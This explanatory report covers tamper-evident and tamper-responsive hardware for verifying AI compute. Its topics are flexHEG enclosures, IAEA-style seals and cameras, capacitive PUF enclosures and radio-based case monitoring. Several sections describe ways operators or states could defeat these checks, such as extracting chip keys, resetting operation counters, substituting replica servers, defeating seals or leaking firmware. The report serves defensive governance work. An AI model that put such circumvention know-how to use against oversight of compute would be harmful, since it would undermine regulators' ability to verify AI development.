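# Tamper-evident hardware for verifying AI compute, and liability for opening it

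## What is tamper-evident hardware, and why would anyone want it on AI chips?

Tamper-evident hardware is built so that interference leaves a lasting sign that a later inspection can find. The foil under the cap of a medicine bottle works this way, and so do the seals that inspectors put on containers of nuclear material. Several research groups now propose making AI accelerators tamper-evident too. These are the chips, such as data-centre GPUs, that carry out the calculations behind AI models. The proposals are part of compute governance, which regulates AI by controlling or checking the use of these chips.

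Regulators focus on chips because they are much easier to control than data, algorithms and finished models. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons for this. Large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, governments can restrict who buys advanced chips, and the number of arithmetic operations in a run is a measurable, if rough, proxy for what the resulting model can do. The EU's AI Act already attaches extra duties to models whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but developers supply that figure themselves. Ansari points out that the EU, the US and the UK all lack an independent technical means of checking such figures.

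### What a check has to establish

The operator runs the hardware day to day and has physical access to it. The verifier, which may be a regulator, a treaty body or a rival state, checks the operator's claims. Broadly, the verifier wants to know where the chips are, what they are running and how much they have computed.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech and a high-tech way to check where chips are. In the low-tech method, inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras. In the high-tech method, a server sends the chip a fresh message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the key is near the server. But it doesn't show where the chip is if somebody has extracted the key,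 because they can use it to reply from one place while the chip runs in another. The report came from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *Summary* of it adds that the security on current chips is not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key.

Claims about how much computing a data centre has done can be checked through what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and the verifier re-runs some of the recorded work on computers that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. This method depends on accurate entries. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, list ways an operator could falsify them, including resetting the counter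 that tallies operations and secretly linking clusters of chips it had declared as separate. The register's totals would still add up after this kind of tampering.

In each case the verifier reads evidence from a machine in somebody else's building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) states that the verifier must establish that the other party could not have tampered with how the evidence was produced. Its design measures the link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world instead of measuring individual chips. That should leave far fewer devices to protect, but an operator who could secretly alter the device on the link would still defeat the check. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on checks between rival states, also treats physical security as a prerequisite, though its design does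 not rely on seals alone.

Tamper-evident hardware can help only with chips that the verifier already knows about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of an AI treaty into keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding hidden ones. Seals and enclosures mainly serve the first. Of the eight treaty proposals the paper compares, seven include on-site inspections, five include tamper-proof cameras and four include verification mechanisms on the chips themselves. Hidden chips are the harder problem. The research institute Epoch AI had identified facilities that house only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it was looking only for large sites.

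### Resistant, evident, responsive, proof

Four terms recur in this literature, and authors do not always keep them apart.

Tamper-resistant hardware is hard to interfere with. A bicycle lock, for example, takes tools and time to defeat, but a thief who picks it may leave no trace.

Tamper-evident hardware shows when someone has interfered with it, although interfering with it may be quite easy. For example, anyone can open a jam jar with a pop-up button in the lid, but the next customer will notice. For AI hardware, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds the condition that the evidence should be easy for an inspector to notice and hard for the attacker to hide. A design can therefore fail because the sign is too faint or because the attacker can repair it before the inspector comes.

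Tamper-responsive hardware takes action when it detects interference. A crude version is the ink tag on a shop's clothes, which bursts and ruins the garment if a thief forces it off. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a chip's response can range from deleting the sensitive information it stores to permanently destroying itself.

Tamper-proof hardware would be hardware that nobody could successfully tamper with. This is an ideal, and products labelled "tamper-proof" usually fall short of it. For example, anyone who buys the matching screwdriver bit can remove the "tamper-proof" screws on the fittings in public toilets.

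This looseness matters when reading the proposals. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls its enclosure tamper-proof, but the enclosure wipes secret keys when it detects an intrusion, which makes it tamper-responsive. Some designs fall between the categories. A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a measurement of random manufacturing variation that serves as an identity or a secret and is very hard to copy. If the enclosure wall supplies the measurement, damage to the wall changes the result and destroys the secret, without needing an alarm or a battery.

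These ideas are older than AI chips. Some mechanical cipher machines erased their key settings when somebody opened the case, and couriers once carried paper keys in containers that showed signs of tampering. Applying these techniques to AI accelerators is not straightforward, because the chips need heavy cooling and very fast connections to one another, so coolant or air and a great deal of data must cross any boundary around them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* also cautions that there is limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice.

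### Who checks whom

How much protection is enough depends on who might attack it. The proposals have three settings in mind.

In domestic regulation, a national regulator checks AI companies and cloud providers on its own territory. Petrie and Aarne treat such a company as a covert adversary, one that will cheat only if it expects not to be caught. The company would involve few people for fear of whistleblowers, and random inspections would limit its physical tampering to a few devices that it could plausibly report as lost. The Volkswagen emissions scandal is an example of this kind of cheating, in which dozens of employees helped modify cars to pass tests they should have failed.

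In export control, the verifier is the government that allowed the sale and the operator is a buyer abroad. Existing controls on chips apply mostly at the point of sale. Ansari notes that they provide no way to verify what the buyer does with the chips afterwards, or to detect chips that reach a forbidden destination through a third country. One remedy is an operating licence, a digital key that the manufacturer or a regulator must renew periodically for the chip to keep working. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), suggests linking early versions of such a licence to the terms of the export licence.

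When rival states check each other under a treaty, Petrie and Aarne expect covert operations that could involve hundreds of specialists. They add that a state under verification may have helped to design or manufacture the protective hardware, and could have built in a subtle weakness while doing so.

CNAS grades the contexts in which such hardware might operate as minimally, covertly or openly adversarial. An "adversary" here is anyone who tries to get round the mechanism, including an ordinary company that wants to avoid a rule. The three settings don't each match a single grade. A cloud provider with a reputation to lose is probably minimally adversarial most of the time. A treaty party that cheats will do so covertly while it wants the treaty's benefits, but may start cheating openly at any time. A smuggler who already holds chips illegally has no reason to worry about a broken seal,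 because no inspector is coming. Tamper evidence depends on inspection. CNAS considers it potentially sufficient where occasional physical inspections are possible, and recommends work towards full tamper-proofing to make inspections less necessary.

Ansari sorts adversaries by their resources. Commercial firms that want to escape licensing costs or reporting duties will mostly attack software and firmware, and defences that already exist in some form on high-end chips can in principle counter these attacks. Well-resourced non-state groups in permissive countries can physically attack a limited number of chips. States have laboratories where specialists can take a chip apart and alter its circuits, but they have to work on one chip at a time, and Ansari considers it economically implausible to do this to thousands. On this account, tamper resistance only has to make circumvention more expensive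 than compliance for firms and non-state groups, and leave detectable evidence when the attacker is a state. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which cannot stop a government from misusing its own nuclear material but has a fair chance of detecting it.

This argument works well for a treaty that limits large training runs, because a cheat would need many chips. Its claim about cost is less secure. Petrie and Aarne think a state that found a weakness in the hardware might set up a systematic process for disabling the protection on many accelerators, and they say the cost per device of defeating the best enclosures is hard to estimate. If the attacker wants a secret, such as a model's weights (the numbers produced by training that define the model), compromising one device may be enough. Ansari regards a backdoor added during design or manufacture, which spreads through an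 entire production run, as the more serious threat from states. Tamper evidence is of little use against it, because nobody would need to open the machines and their seals would be intact.

### Checking the past and binding the future

The most developed proposal for AI chips is called flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. Petrie, Aarne and their co-authors describe it in a series of reports for ARIA, a British public research funder. It has two main parts. The first is a guarantee processor, ideally small and open to audit, which sits between the accelerator and the outside world and monitors the data and instructions that pass through. It can sign a statement that a model took fewer than a given number of operations to train, without disclosing the model or the exact count. The second is a secure enclosure, a physical boundary that detects or records a breach. It protects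 the processor, the accelerator and the secret key used for signing. The enclosure may surround a single chip, a tray, a rack or a whole room.

How strong the enclosure must be depends on the kind of promise the operator wants to make. Petrie and Aarne draw a distinction on this point that matters most for the rest of this report.

Suppose a company claims that its chips took part in no large training run last year. The guarantee processors signed records throughout the year, and in January an inspector examines a random sample of the enclosures and finds them intact. If the enclosures are hard to open and restore without leaving a trace, the verifier can conclude that large-scale tampering is unlikely and rely on the records. If some enclosures are broken, the verifier can discount the records from those machines and investigate. The enclosures don't have to prevent tampering for this to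 work. Petrie and Aarne hold that a tamper-evident enclosure is sufficient for this kind of verification, so long as tampering with a large number of devices could not go undetected.

Now suppose the company promises that its chips will take part in no such run next year. A seal cannot enforce that promise, because the company could break open every enclosure, disconnect the guarantee processors and begin training. The broken seals would be evidence of tampering, but they would not stop the training. To enforce the promise, the enclosure must respond to a break-in by permanently disabling the accelerator before an attacker can bypass the guarantee logic or extract the keys.

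The second kind of enclosure is much harder to build than a tamper-evident one. Petrie and Aarne think that a tamper-evident enclosure would probably need neither a battery nor a self-destruct mechanism, and they propose a project to produce a version for existing data centres within one to three years. Petrie and colleagues expect that the first systems might rely heavily on locks, seals, simple sensors and cameras. Accidents also do more damage with the second kind, because a disabling mechanism that goes off by mistake destroys a working accelerator, while a seal that tears by mistake only leaves the operator with something to explain. Keeping false positives rare is therefore one of the design goals.

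Verification and enforcement also differ politically. Petrie and colleagues argue that flexHEGs that only verify would give states no new coercive power. Chips that enforce rules would make it difficult even for a powerful state to abandon an agreement on its own. Weaker states might welcome this, but powerful ones might refuse to sign because of it. Ansari expects many governments to reject any arrangement that lets a single foreign authority switch off their chips.

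### When an honest operator breaks the seal

A tamper-evident seal does little to physically stop someone from opening the hardware. It deters tampering because the operator faces consequences if an inspector finds it broken, but the technical proposals include little about those consequences. Koopmanschap and Barten, for instance, analyze only technical feasibility and set legal frictions aside.

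Honest operators sometimes open sealed hardware too, because accelerators fail and technicians have to reach them. They may also find a seal already broken. For security, Petrie and Aarne would prefer an enclosure that nobody can open once it has closed, but they acknowledge that the more accelerators it holds, the more likely one of them is to need maintenance. They also want protocols to stop people from disguising tampering as maintenance. An opening (any breach of the sealed boundary, whether authorised, accidental or hostile) therefore does not by itself show cheating, which is the innocent-access problem.

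How the law should treat an opening then depends largely on the operator's state of mind, and there are three standard positions. Under strict liability, the operator is liable for the opening even without proof of intent or carelessness, although some versions allow a defence of due diligence. Under negligence-based liability, the operator is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under intent-based liability, it is liable only if it knew what it was doing or acted for a forbidden purpose.

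## How do seals, cameras and inspections show that a machine has been opened?

A penalty for opening a sealed machine deters people only if the verifier can tell that someone opened it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has worked on this problem since the 1960s. Its inspectors seal containers of nuclear material and return months or years later to check whether anyone has opened them. Their methods are a natural starting point for data centres, although a hall full of running computers is harder to seal than a store of spent fuel.

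### One seal from start to finish

The IAEA's traditional seal, the metal cap, is made of copper and brass and is no larger than a coin. Its cap snaps onto a base, and the two grip a loop of wire that runs around whatever the inspector wants to keep shut.

Staff mark each seal so that it can be identified before it leaves headquarters in Vienna. They scratch the inside, melt solder onto it and photograph the result, Heidi Smartt, a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories in the US, told the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The seal also has a number, but a forger can put any number on a blank. The scratches and solder smears are much harder to copy because they are random and hidden once the seal is closed. This protects against someone removing the genuine seal, opening the container and fitting a look-alike.

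On site, the inspector threads the wire and snaps on the cap. According to the IAEA, inspectors record each seal's marking before they apply it. Without that record, nobody could later show that the seal belonged on that container.

The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) defines a sealing system as the container, the wire and the seal together. Inspectors have to check all three on the return visit, because someone could cut through the container wall and leave the seal intact. To help detect such cuts, the IAEA has also used a laser scanner that maps the cracks, pits and dents on a container's surface. Comparing the map with an earlier one can show whether anyone has cut the container and welded it up again.

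The inspector then cuts the wire, fits a new seal and takes every part of the old one back to Vienna, so the operator keeps no genuine pieces. Staff there compare the inside of the cap with the picture taken before the seal was sent out. A copy might look perfect from the outside, but its scratches would not match the picture. This takes a lot of work, since the IAEA verified more than 17,000 passive seals in 2021. It is also slow, so the inspector has usually left the site before anyone knows the result.

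The IAEA's *New Seals to Verify the Use of Nuclear Material and Technology* describes a newer design meant to close that gap, an aluminium and polycarbonate seal with patterns etched into its parts. An inspector can check the seal on the spot with a handheld reader. The reader also logs who attached the seal, where and when, and who checked it later, all of which inspectors used to record by hand. The IAEA planned to expand use of the seal from 2023 and eventually to replace all the metal caps.

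### Seals that record the time of an opening

A metal cap seal does not record when it was broken, so a verifier who finds one broken knows only that it happened between two visits. If the operator's technicians entered the room forty times in that period, the operator could blame the break on any of those entries.

The COBRA seal uses a bundle of plastic optical fibres instead of a wire. Closing the seal cuts some of the fibres at random, so light shone through the loop produces a pattern unique to that seal. The inspector photographs the pattern straight after installation and again on the next visit. A match shows that the seal is the original and the loop is intact. The IAEA has deployed about 2,000 of these seals a year, typically alongside a metal cap for extra reliability.

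On underwater containers, the IAEA uses sealing bolts that an inspector reads with ultrasound. Metal discs scattered inside the bolt give it an identity, and a separate part breaks if anyone tries to remove it, so the inspector can still identify a broken bolt. This would help distinguish innocent access to AI hardware from tampering. An accident or repair could break a genuine seal but would not replace it with a counterfeit, so an intact seal with the wrong identity is very hard to explain innocently.

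The electronic optical sealing system, which the IAEA designed for places where people need periodic access, is probably the closest match to a data centre's needs. It sends a pulse of laser light around a fibre loop about eight times a second and records the date, time and duration of every opening. In 2011 the IAEA knew of no way to splice the fibre in the time between two pulses. The loop can be more than a kilometre long, and inspectors can read the seal remotely.

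The seal's record can be trusted only if the housing that holds it is secure. Switches and a layer of fine wire inside the housing detect attempts to open it or drill through it, and the seal then erases the secret keys it uses to authenticate and encrypt its data. This response makes the housing tamper-responsive, while the loop is tamper-evident. A backup battery that lasts about ten years keeps the erasure working if the main batteries fail.

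If a seal records when it was opened, inspectors can check the operator's explanation. For example, if the seal recorded an opening from 02:10 to 02:35 on a Tuesday and the operator says it was for a repair, there should be a repair order for that machine and a record of who carried it out. However, a seal that records times is more complicated. Its main batteries need changing every two years, and both sides must trust its electronics.

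Electronic seals also reduce the need for an inspector to be present each time. The IAEA lets the operator's or the state's own staff attach one, provided that inspectors verify it before anyone detaches it. Even that verification may be too much work at Sweden's planned repository for spent nuclear fuel. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017) expects workers there to seal and unseal transport casks roughly every day for several decades, and warns that sending an inspector for every seal would be onerous for the IAEA. A large data centre with frequent repairs would have the same difficulty. But a seal that the operator applies and removes has to resist tampering by someone who has plenty of time alone with it.

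### How cameras and seals cover each other's gaps

A seal can show that a container was opened but not what anyone did while it was open, whereas a camera can show who came and what they carried away. The IAEA sets its cameras to take at least two pictures of any removal, so that a reviewer can see which way the object went. For example, if the quickest possible removal takes ten minutes, the camera must take a picture at least every five minutes.

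A camera's pictures show nothing if the lights fail, so the IAEA has developed battery-powered lamps as a backup. Someone may also tamper with a camera or block its lens. Cameras work best in places like storage ponds, where few ordinary activities look like the removal of nuclear material. In a busy room, a reviewer has to separate suspicious movements from many routine ones.

Seals and cameras work better together. Seals protect the cameras and their signal cables, and opening an electronic seal can trigger a camera to take pictures. In the IAEA's newer cameras, the sensitive parts sit inside a sealed, tamper-indicating core, so other parties can replace the remaining parts without making the images less trustworthy. These cameras also have long-lasting batteries and three layers of cryptographic protection for their data.

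When nuclear material is hard to reach and re-measure, the IAEA often covers each credible route for removing it with two devices that do not fail in the same way. These may be two different types of seal, a seal and a camera, or two surveillance systems that use different techniques. A second seal of the same type would add much less protection, because an attacker who had learned to defeat one could defeat both.

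This equipment is dependable in daily use. The IAEA reported in August 2025 that its digital surveillance systems and electronic seals had been available more than 99.9 per cent of the time. That figure measures whether the devices were working, not whether a skilled attacker could get past them. The IAEA still treats that as an open question, and in *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) it asks member states for help with more secure containment systems, cameras that do not depend on visible light, and quicker detection of breaches in equipment that runs unattended.

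### What happened when researchers attacked seals

The best-known evidence on attacks against seals comes from the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, led by Roger Johnston, which later worked at Argonne National Laboratory. In *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, Johnston and Garcia report that the team defeated all 94 seals it studied. These included passive and electronic seals, both commercial and US government, and most were in widespread use, including for critical applications. Los Alamos National Laboratory (1997) counted 132 successful entries, in which the researchers reached what the seal protected without being detected.

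Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002) extended the team's assessment to 198 more seals in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*. In *New Tamper-Indicating Seals*, Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2006) wrote that neither the tamper-evident packaging on consumer goods nor the seals used for cargo, warehouses and factories reliably detect tampering.

They blamed the basic design of conventional seals as well as poor products. A conventional seal has to store the evidence of tampering until an inspector arrives, which gives the attacker time to hide or erase it. They proposed "anti-evidence" seals, which store a secret when they are applied and destroy it at the moment of tampering, so that the attacker would have to recreate the lost secret. The IAEA's electronic seal erases its key for a similar reason, although this protects the electronics and not the loop.

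These results are decades old and apply most directly to the cheap labels, tapes and wire loops that a regulator in a hurry would buy from a catalogue. They do not cover the IAEA's new passive seal, which came much later. The totals count successes by specialists who set out to defeat seals, and do not measure how often an attack would get past a trained inspector with a reference image and a second device to consult. The IAEA has an independent body look for weaknesses in every sealing system it authorises, while a buyer of catalogue seals may have no comparable assessment.

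Johnston (2006), in *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals*, argues that any seal can be defeated and that manufacturers, vendors and users typically overestimate, often greatly, how hard their seals are to defeat. He also argues that there is no best seal, because the right choice depends on the adversary, the consequences of failure, staff training and the container. A supplier's assurance that a seal is secure is therefore weak evidence, and a verifier would do better to hire a hostile team to attack the whole arrangement before relying on it.

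### Where the seals would go in a data centre

The table lists four places where seals could go in a data centre. They are inferred from nuclear practice, not taken from a published standard. One involves a network tap, which records a digital fingerprint of the traffic passing through a cable so that the verifier can later check what the machines were doing.

| Position of the seal | What an intact seal would indicate | What would remain unprotected |
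|---|---|---|
| Server lid | Nobody has reached the chips through the lid | The other sides of the case |
| Rack door | Nobody has taken out or swapped a server through the door | The sides and back of the rack, and the openings for cables |
| Cable connector | Nobody has unplugged or rerouted that connection | The rest of the cable |
| Network tap housing | Nobody has opened the tap | Any other cable that carries traffic around it |

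If every lid has its own seal, a repair breaks only one seal and exposes only one machine, but a large site would need many thousands of seals. A fibre loop along an entire row of racks would need far fewer devices, but each repair would unseal the whole row. The cheapest option is a stick-on label over the edge of each lid, but the IAEA uses adhesive seals only for temporary jobs of 24 hours or less.

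The seal also has to be on the right machine, because a seal on a replica could stay intact for years after the real machine had gone. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) discusses a case in which US prosecutors accused three men linked to the server manufacturer Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme, described in a 2026 indictment, deceived inspectors by using non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers in place of servers that had already gone. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

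Avellar and Grunewald conclude from the case that inspectors should check the identity of the people who meet them against names submitted in advance, test whether the equipment works, and look for signs of interference with its labels. They regard serial numbers as a useful first screen. For stronger confirmation, they suggest switching a chip on and having it prove its identity with its secret key. The key helps show which chip is present, while the seal helps show whether anyone has had access to it.

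Another of their proposals requires no site visit. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, could pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby embassy or consulate. A chip that had left the country would be difficult to produce in time. If a chip were inside a sealed server, the owner would have to break the seal to comply, so the request would need to authorise opening the server.

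### Cameras, access records and the people who inspect

Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective but expensive, and remote video as moderately effective. Video is cheaper because nobody has to travel. Its main weakness is that an operator might replace the live picture with a synthetic one, which AI now makes much easier.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing each fixed camera in view of at least one other, so that the second camera records anyone who interferes with the first. Each camera should also hold a cryptographic certificate in its hardware, so that the auditor can confirm that the pictures come from that device. During the session, the auditor should make unexpected requests, such as asking staff to hold up a code or open a particular rack. Laser scanners could watch the same area independently, as they do at some nuclear sites, so that an attacker would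 have to fool both systems at once. The IAEA's cameras are not commercially available. Avellar and Grunewald identify an ordinary commercial model that seems suitable, but they could not confirm that it records location and time in the way they want.

In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy suggests building such checks into the data centre itself. He starts from attestation, in which a chip proves to an outsider that it is genuine and has current security updates. Processors, AI accelerators and network chips can already do this, but only piecemeal. He would extend attestation across the whole building and combine it with physical security that outsiders can check, including tamper-evident cameras open to third parties and verifiable access controls.

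Attestation can show what software is running, but a verifier also needs evidence such as camera footage to tell who has been near the hardware. With both, the verifier could compare several records of the same event. In the earlier example of a seal that recorded an opening at 02:10, the door system should show a technician entering shortly before, the camera should show that person at the right rack, and the chip should return the expected responses when it restarts. If the door system recorded no entry, someone would need to explain the discrepancy.

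This comparison works only if the operator cannot secretly change the records. An access log on the operator's own computer adds little, because a company willing to open the machine could also edit the log. The access controls therefore have to be verifiable. For instance, the system could send the verifier a signed copy of each log entry as it is made. Aarne's proposal is a short talk, not an engineering design. He says much of the technology exists in some form but still needs research and development, and that governments cannot mandate it or write agreements about it without precise standards.

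An operator will worry that inspectors might steal model weights or trade secrets, and a verifier will worry that the operator might bribe or mislead them. Naci Cankaya's working draft for MIRI, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, addresses the operator's worry by proposing that it be allowed to insist on inspection teams of people from diverse backgrounds who watch one another. This should also make bribery harder, since the operator would have to corrupt several people with different loyalties.

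### Why seals do not replace watching the building

Cankaya considers seals and PUFs helpful layers of defence, but he assumes cameras, sensors or even vetted guards will monitor the hardware for as long as it is in use. He plans for the hardest case, in which the operator is a government working with all its companies.

Cankaya doubts that anyone will achieve full assurance against tampering by a highly capable adversary in the near future, if ever, mainly because the verifier does not know what such an adversary can do. An assessment can show that a seal resists the attacks its testers thought of, but a state may have developed others in secret. He also points out that an attacker can build a replica of the whole arrangement and practise on it privately. The attacker would then use only the methods that had worked reliably, and the verifier would not see the failures.

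Continuous monitoring makes this preparation less useful. A team that can defeat a seal in the laboratory still has to enter the real building, reach the machine and defeat the seal there while cameras and guards are watching. Cankaya argues that the attacker must get through every layer at the same time, on every attempt, and a covert adversary fails if it is seen even once.

His draft would therefore have the verifier continuously monitor the perimeter, the people who go in and out and the devices they handle, the cabling of its own taps and sensors, and any suspicious radio or acoustic signals from the servers. The verifier would check the seals only occasionally, on a random sample of machines. The draft treats foreign-made chips as untrusted even after an inspection, because they may contain a backdoor from the factory.

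These points are Cankaya's expert judgement, based on his research and conversations with security experts rather than on a trial, and he invites readers to correct them. The Los Alamos results do support his caution about relying on seals alone, and the IAEA follows the same principle by regularly pairing independent devices.

CNAS's more favourable view of seals backed by occasional inspections does not necessarily conflict with his. Good seals, reliable access records and unannounced visits could well be enough for a cloud company under domestic regulation. Between rival states, permanent monitoring seems hard to avoid, and the seals would mainly cover what guards and cameras cannot see, such as the inside of a server that a technician has legitimately removed from its rack.

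## How do enclosures and chips detect an opening by themselves?

Guards and cameras cannot see inside a closed server. Makers of cryptographic equipment have long handled this problem by building sensors into the case. In one approach, a circuit continuously monitors the walls and raises an alarm when a reading changes. In another, the walls contain a physical unclonable function (PUF), a structure whose physical properties are used to generate a secret key, so damaging the walls destroys the key.

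### Monitoring the walls

The simplest sensor is a switch that changes position when someone lifts the lid. It doesn't detect someone breaking in through the side, so better-protected devices have a conductive mesh in their walls, a fine metal track that winds back and forth to cover the whole surface.

A circuit inside the enclosure sends a small current through the track and measures its resistance. If a drill cuts the track, the current stops and the resistance rises sharply. Other designs measure capacitance, the charge that two nearby conductors can hold at a given voltage. Damage to either conductor changes the capacitance. The circuit compares each reading with a reference value from the factory. When the difference exceeds a fixed threshold, the circuit raises an alarm and the device erases its secrets.

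The threshold is difficult to set because readings drift with temperature and age. A threshold close to the reference value will cause false alarms, while a looser one may miss a small, careful intrusion. Better sensors reduce this problem but don't eliminate it.

Petrie and Aarne suggest adding sensors for radiation, lasers, voltage disturbances, temperature and how fast the temperature changes. They would spread the sensors around the enclosure and let each one trigger the response independently, so that an attacker could not focus on a single critical part. But each added sensor is another possible source of false alarms.

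Monitoring also needs constant power. According to *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* (2018), manufacturers relied on battery-backed monitoring for decades. Maringer and Hiller (2025), in *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection*, point out that this monitoring has to stay on from the day the device leaves a trusted factory, even though the device itself may run for only a fraction of its life. Otherwise an attacker could open it undetected in a warehouse or on a lorry. The alarm is no longer reliable once the battery runs out.

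### Making a key from the enclosure

An enclosure based on a PUF needs no battery because it does not have to detect a break-in as it happens. The best-documented example is B-TREPID, a thin envelope introduced in 2018 that wraps around a circuit board. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022) describes its construction and analyses how such enclosures behave.

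The envelope measures 18.5 by 9 centimetres and is about 0.3 millimetres thick. It contains two layers of 16 copper electrodes, with a plastic film between the layers. The electrodes are 0.1 millimetres wide and 0.1 millimetres apart. Every electrode in one layer crosses every electrode in the other, which gives 256 crossings, each with its own capacitance. Tiny variations in manufacturing make the capacitances different in every envelope, and the manufacturer could not reproduce them.

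The device turns them into a key as follows:

1. **Measure the boundary.** A circuit inside the envelope measures the differences between pairs of capacitances. Taking differences removes much of the variation that affects whole electrodes, and leaves 128 values.
2. **Turn the values into digits.** The device sorts each value into one of several ranges. The ranges together form a long string of digits.
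3. **Correct the noise.** Repeated measurements never agree exactly, so some digits will be wrong. When the manufacturer first sets up the device, it stores correction data that allow the device to recover the original string from a slightly different one. These data should reveal nothing useful about the key.
4. **Derive the key.** The device calculates a key from the corrected string and uses it to decrypt its other keys. It repeats the whole process every time it starts, so it never has to store the key while the power is off.

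If someone drills through the envelope, some of the values change too much for the correction to repair. The device then derives the wrong key, and anything that needs the right key to decrypt it stays encrypted. Garb and colleagues report that a hole 0.3 millimetres wide destroys two electrodes. The envelope's readings contain at most an estimated 560 bits of randomness, as much as 560 coin tosses, and the hole removes 80 of those bits.

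The correction step that removes noise may also remove the effects of an attack. Garb and colleagues studied this problem with measurements from 115 units of a related design that covers one side of a board. The measured capacitances had a standard deviation of 30 femtofarads (a femtofarad is a millionth of a billionth of a farad), while random noise had a standard deviation of only 1.7. Temperature was a larger problem. Individual values shifted by as much as 20 femtofarads between 20°C and 60°C, even after the researchers removed the drift common to each group of electrodes. A device may therefore need to tolerate large changes to keep working on a hot day, but too much tolerance may let it keep working with a hole in its wall.

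Their solution is an error-correcting code that repairs ordinary noise but leaves too much uncertainty for an attacker who has destroyed part of the envelope. In a simulation based on the measured data, a 306-bit secret gave 100 bits of security, so the attacker would still face about 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities. The result is promising for the code, but the researchers did not test a finished product against a hostile team.

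### What came after B-TREPID

Later work has focused on making these enclosures easier to produce and proving how secure they are. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (2019) introduced the one-sided cover, partly because older enclosures needed specialised equipment, which had discouraged their adoption. Another group shrank the measuring circuit to a chip about five millimetres across. The chip is faster because it takes 16 readings at a time, but Garb and colleagues note that it is also less accurate.

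Maringer and Hiller calculate that, in principle, a PUF enclosure needs at least 459 readings for 128-bit security, a common standard for cryptographic keys. This assumes what they consider a practical scenario, with three bits from each reading. They also show that 1,400 readings are enough in two attack scenarios. B-TREPID provides 128 readings. The comparison is rough because the number needed depends on what the attacker can do, but it suggests that a secure enclosure needs a larger or more detailed mesh. Maringer and Hiller also prove that one earlier implementation must either leak information through its correction data or be insecure in some other way.

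These are mathematical limits, and a real enclosure may fall short of them for other reasons. Researchers have built and measured dozens of PUF enclosures, but the technology does not yet have the long record in the field that battery-backed meshes have.

### Which of the two suits an accelerator?

| | Continuously monitored mesh | PUF enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | Needed whenever external power is off | Not needed |
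| Reaction time | Around a millisecond | Possibly seconds, to regenerate the key |
| Break-in while the power is off | Triggers the alarm at once | Prevents the device from recovering its key at the next start |
| Effect of a false alarm | Erases stored secrets | Blocks the device from starting correctly, though another attempt may succeed |

Petrie and Aarne estimated the reaction times. Measuring the enclosure accounts for only part of the delay, because Garb and colleagues took all 128 readings in just 50 milliseconds with their more accurate circuit. But even a short delay matters while the machine is running, because the key is then in use inside the device, and an attacker who got through the wall quickly might reach it before the next check.

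For this reason, Petrie and Aarne think a PUF might have to be paired with active sensing. The foil enclosure that Maringer and Hiller use as their model already pairs the two, with a faster detection mechanism for when the device is switched on. The combination seems well suited to data centres, where accelerators have external power most of the time, so active sensing can protect them while they run. The PUF can protect them in transit, in storage and during a power cut.

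Maringer and Hiller report that designers aim for a PUF key to fail less than once in a million attempts, or even once in a billion. If a site restarted 100,000 separately enclosed accelerators once a day, a failure rate of one in a million would cause about 36 false alarms a year, while one in a billion would cause about one every 27 years. If random noise caused the failure, the device could measure again. A device with a battery-backed alarm can't retry after a false alarm, because its secrets have already been erased.

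A PUF has another weakness if it is meant to enforce a rule about future use. Destroying the key stops an accelerator only if the accelerator needs something that the key decrypts, such as its firmware, the low-level software that operates the chip. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker would need to obtain the firmware only once to unlock all its devices, and that a single employee of the chip's manufacturer could leak it. The PUF would still reveal the tampering, because the damaged device could no longer sign valid records.

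### Filling the case with radio waves

A mesh has to surround everything it protects, which is awkward for a whole server. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) tests a method that monitors the space inside the case instead. One antenna sends a radio signal, and another receives it after it has bounced off the metal walls and components. The pattern of reflections is a fingerprint of the interior. Opening the lid, moving a cable or inserting a probe changes the pattern, and a large enough change sets off an alarm.

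Staat and colleagues tested this with a robot that pushed needles through holes in the lid. In an empty metal box, the system detected a needle a tenth of a millimetre thick once it was 16 millimetres inside. In a working server, where fans and temperature changes disturb the signal, it reliably detected needles one millimetre thick at a depth of 40 millimetres for ten days. The method can be added to existing machines. Unlike a mesh, it also allows a technician to open the case for repairs, close it and record a new reference pattern, which is a considerable advantage. However, the verifier must be able to trust whoever records the new pattern, because the system will treat any device left inside as part of the normal interior.

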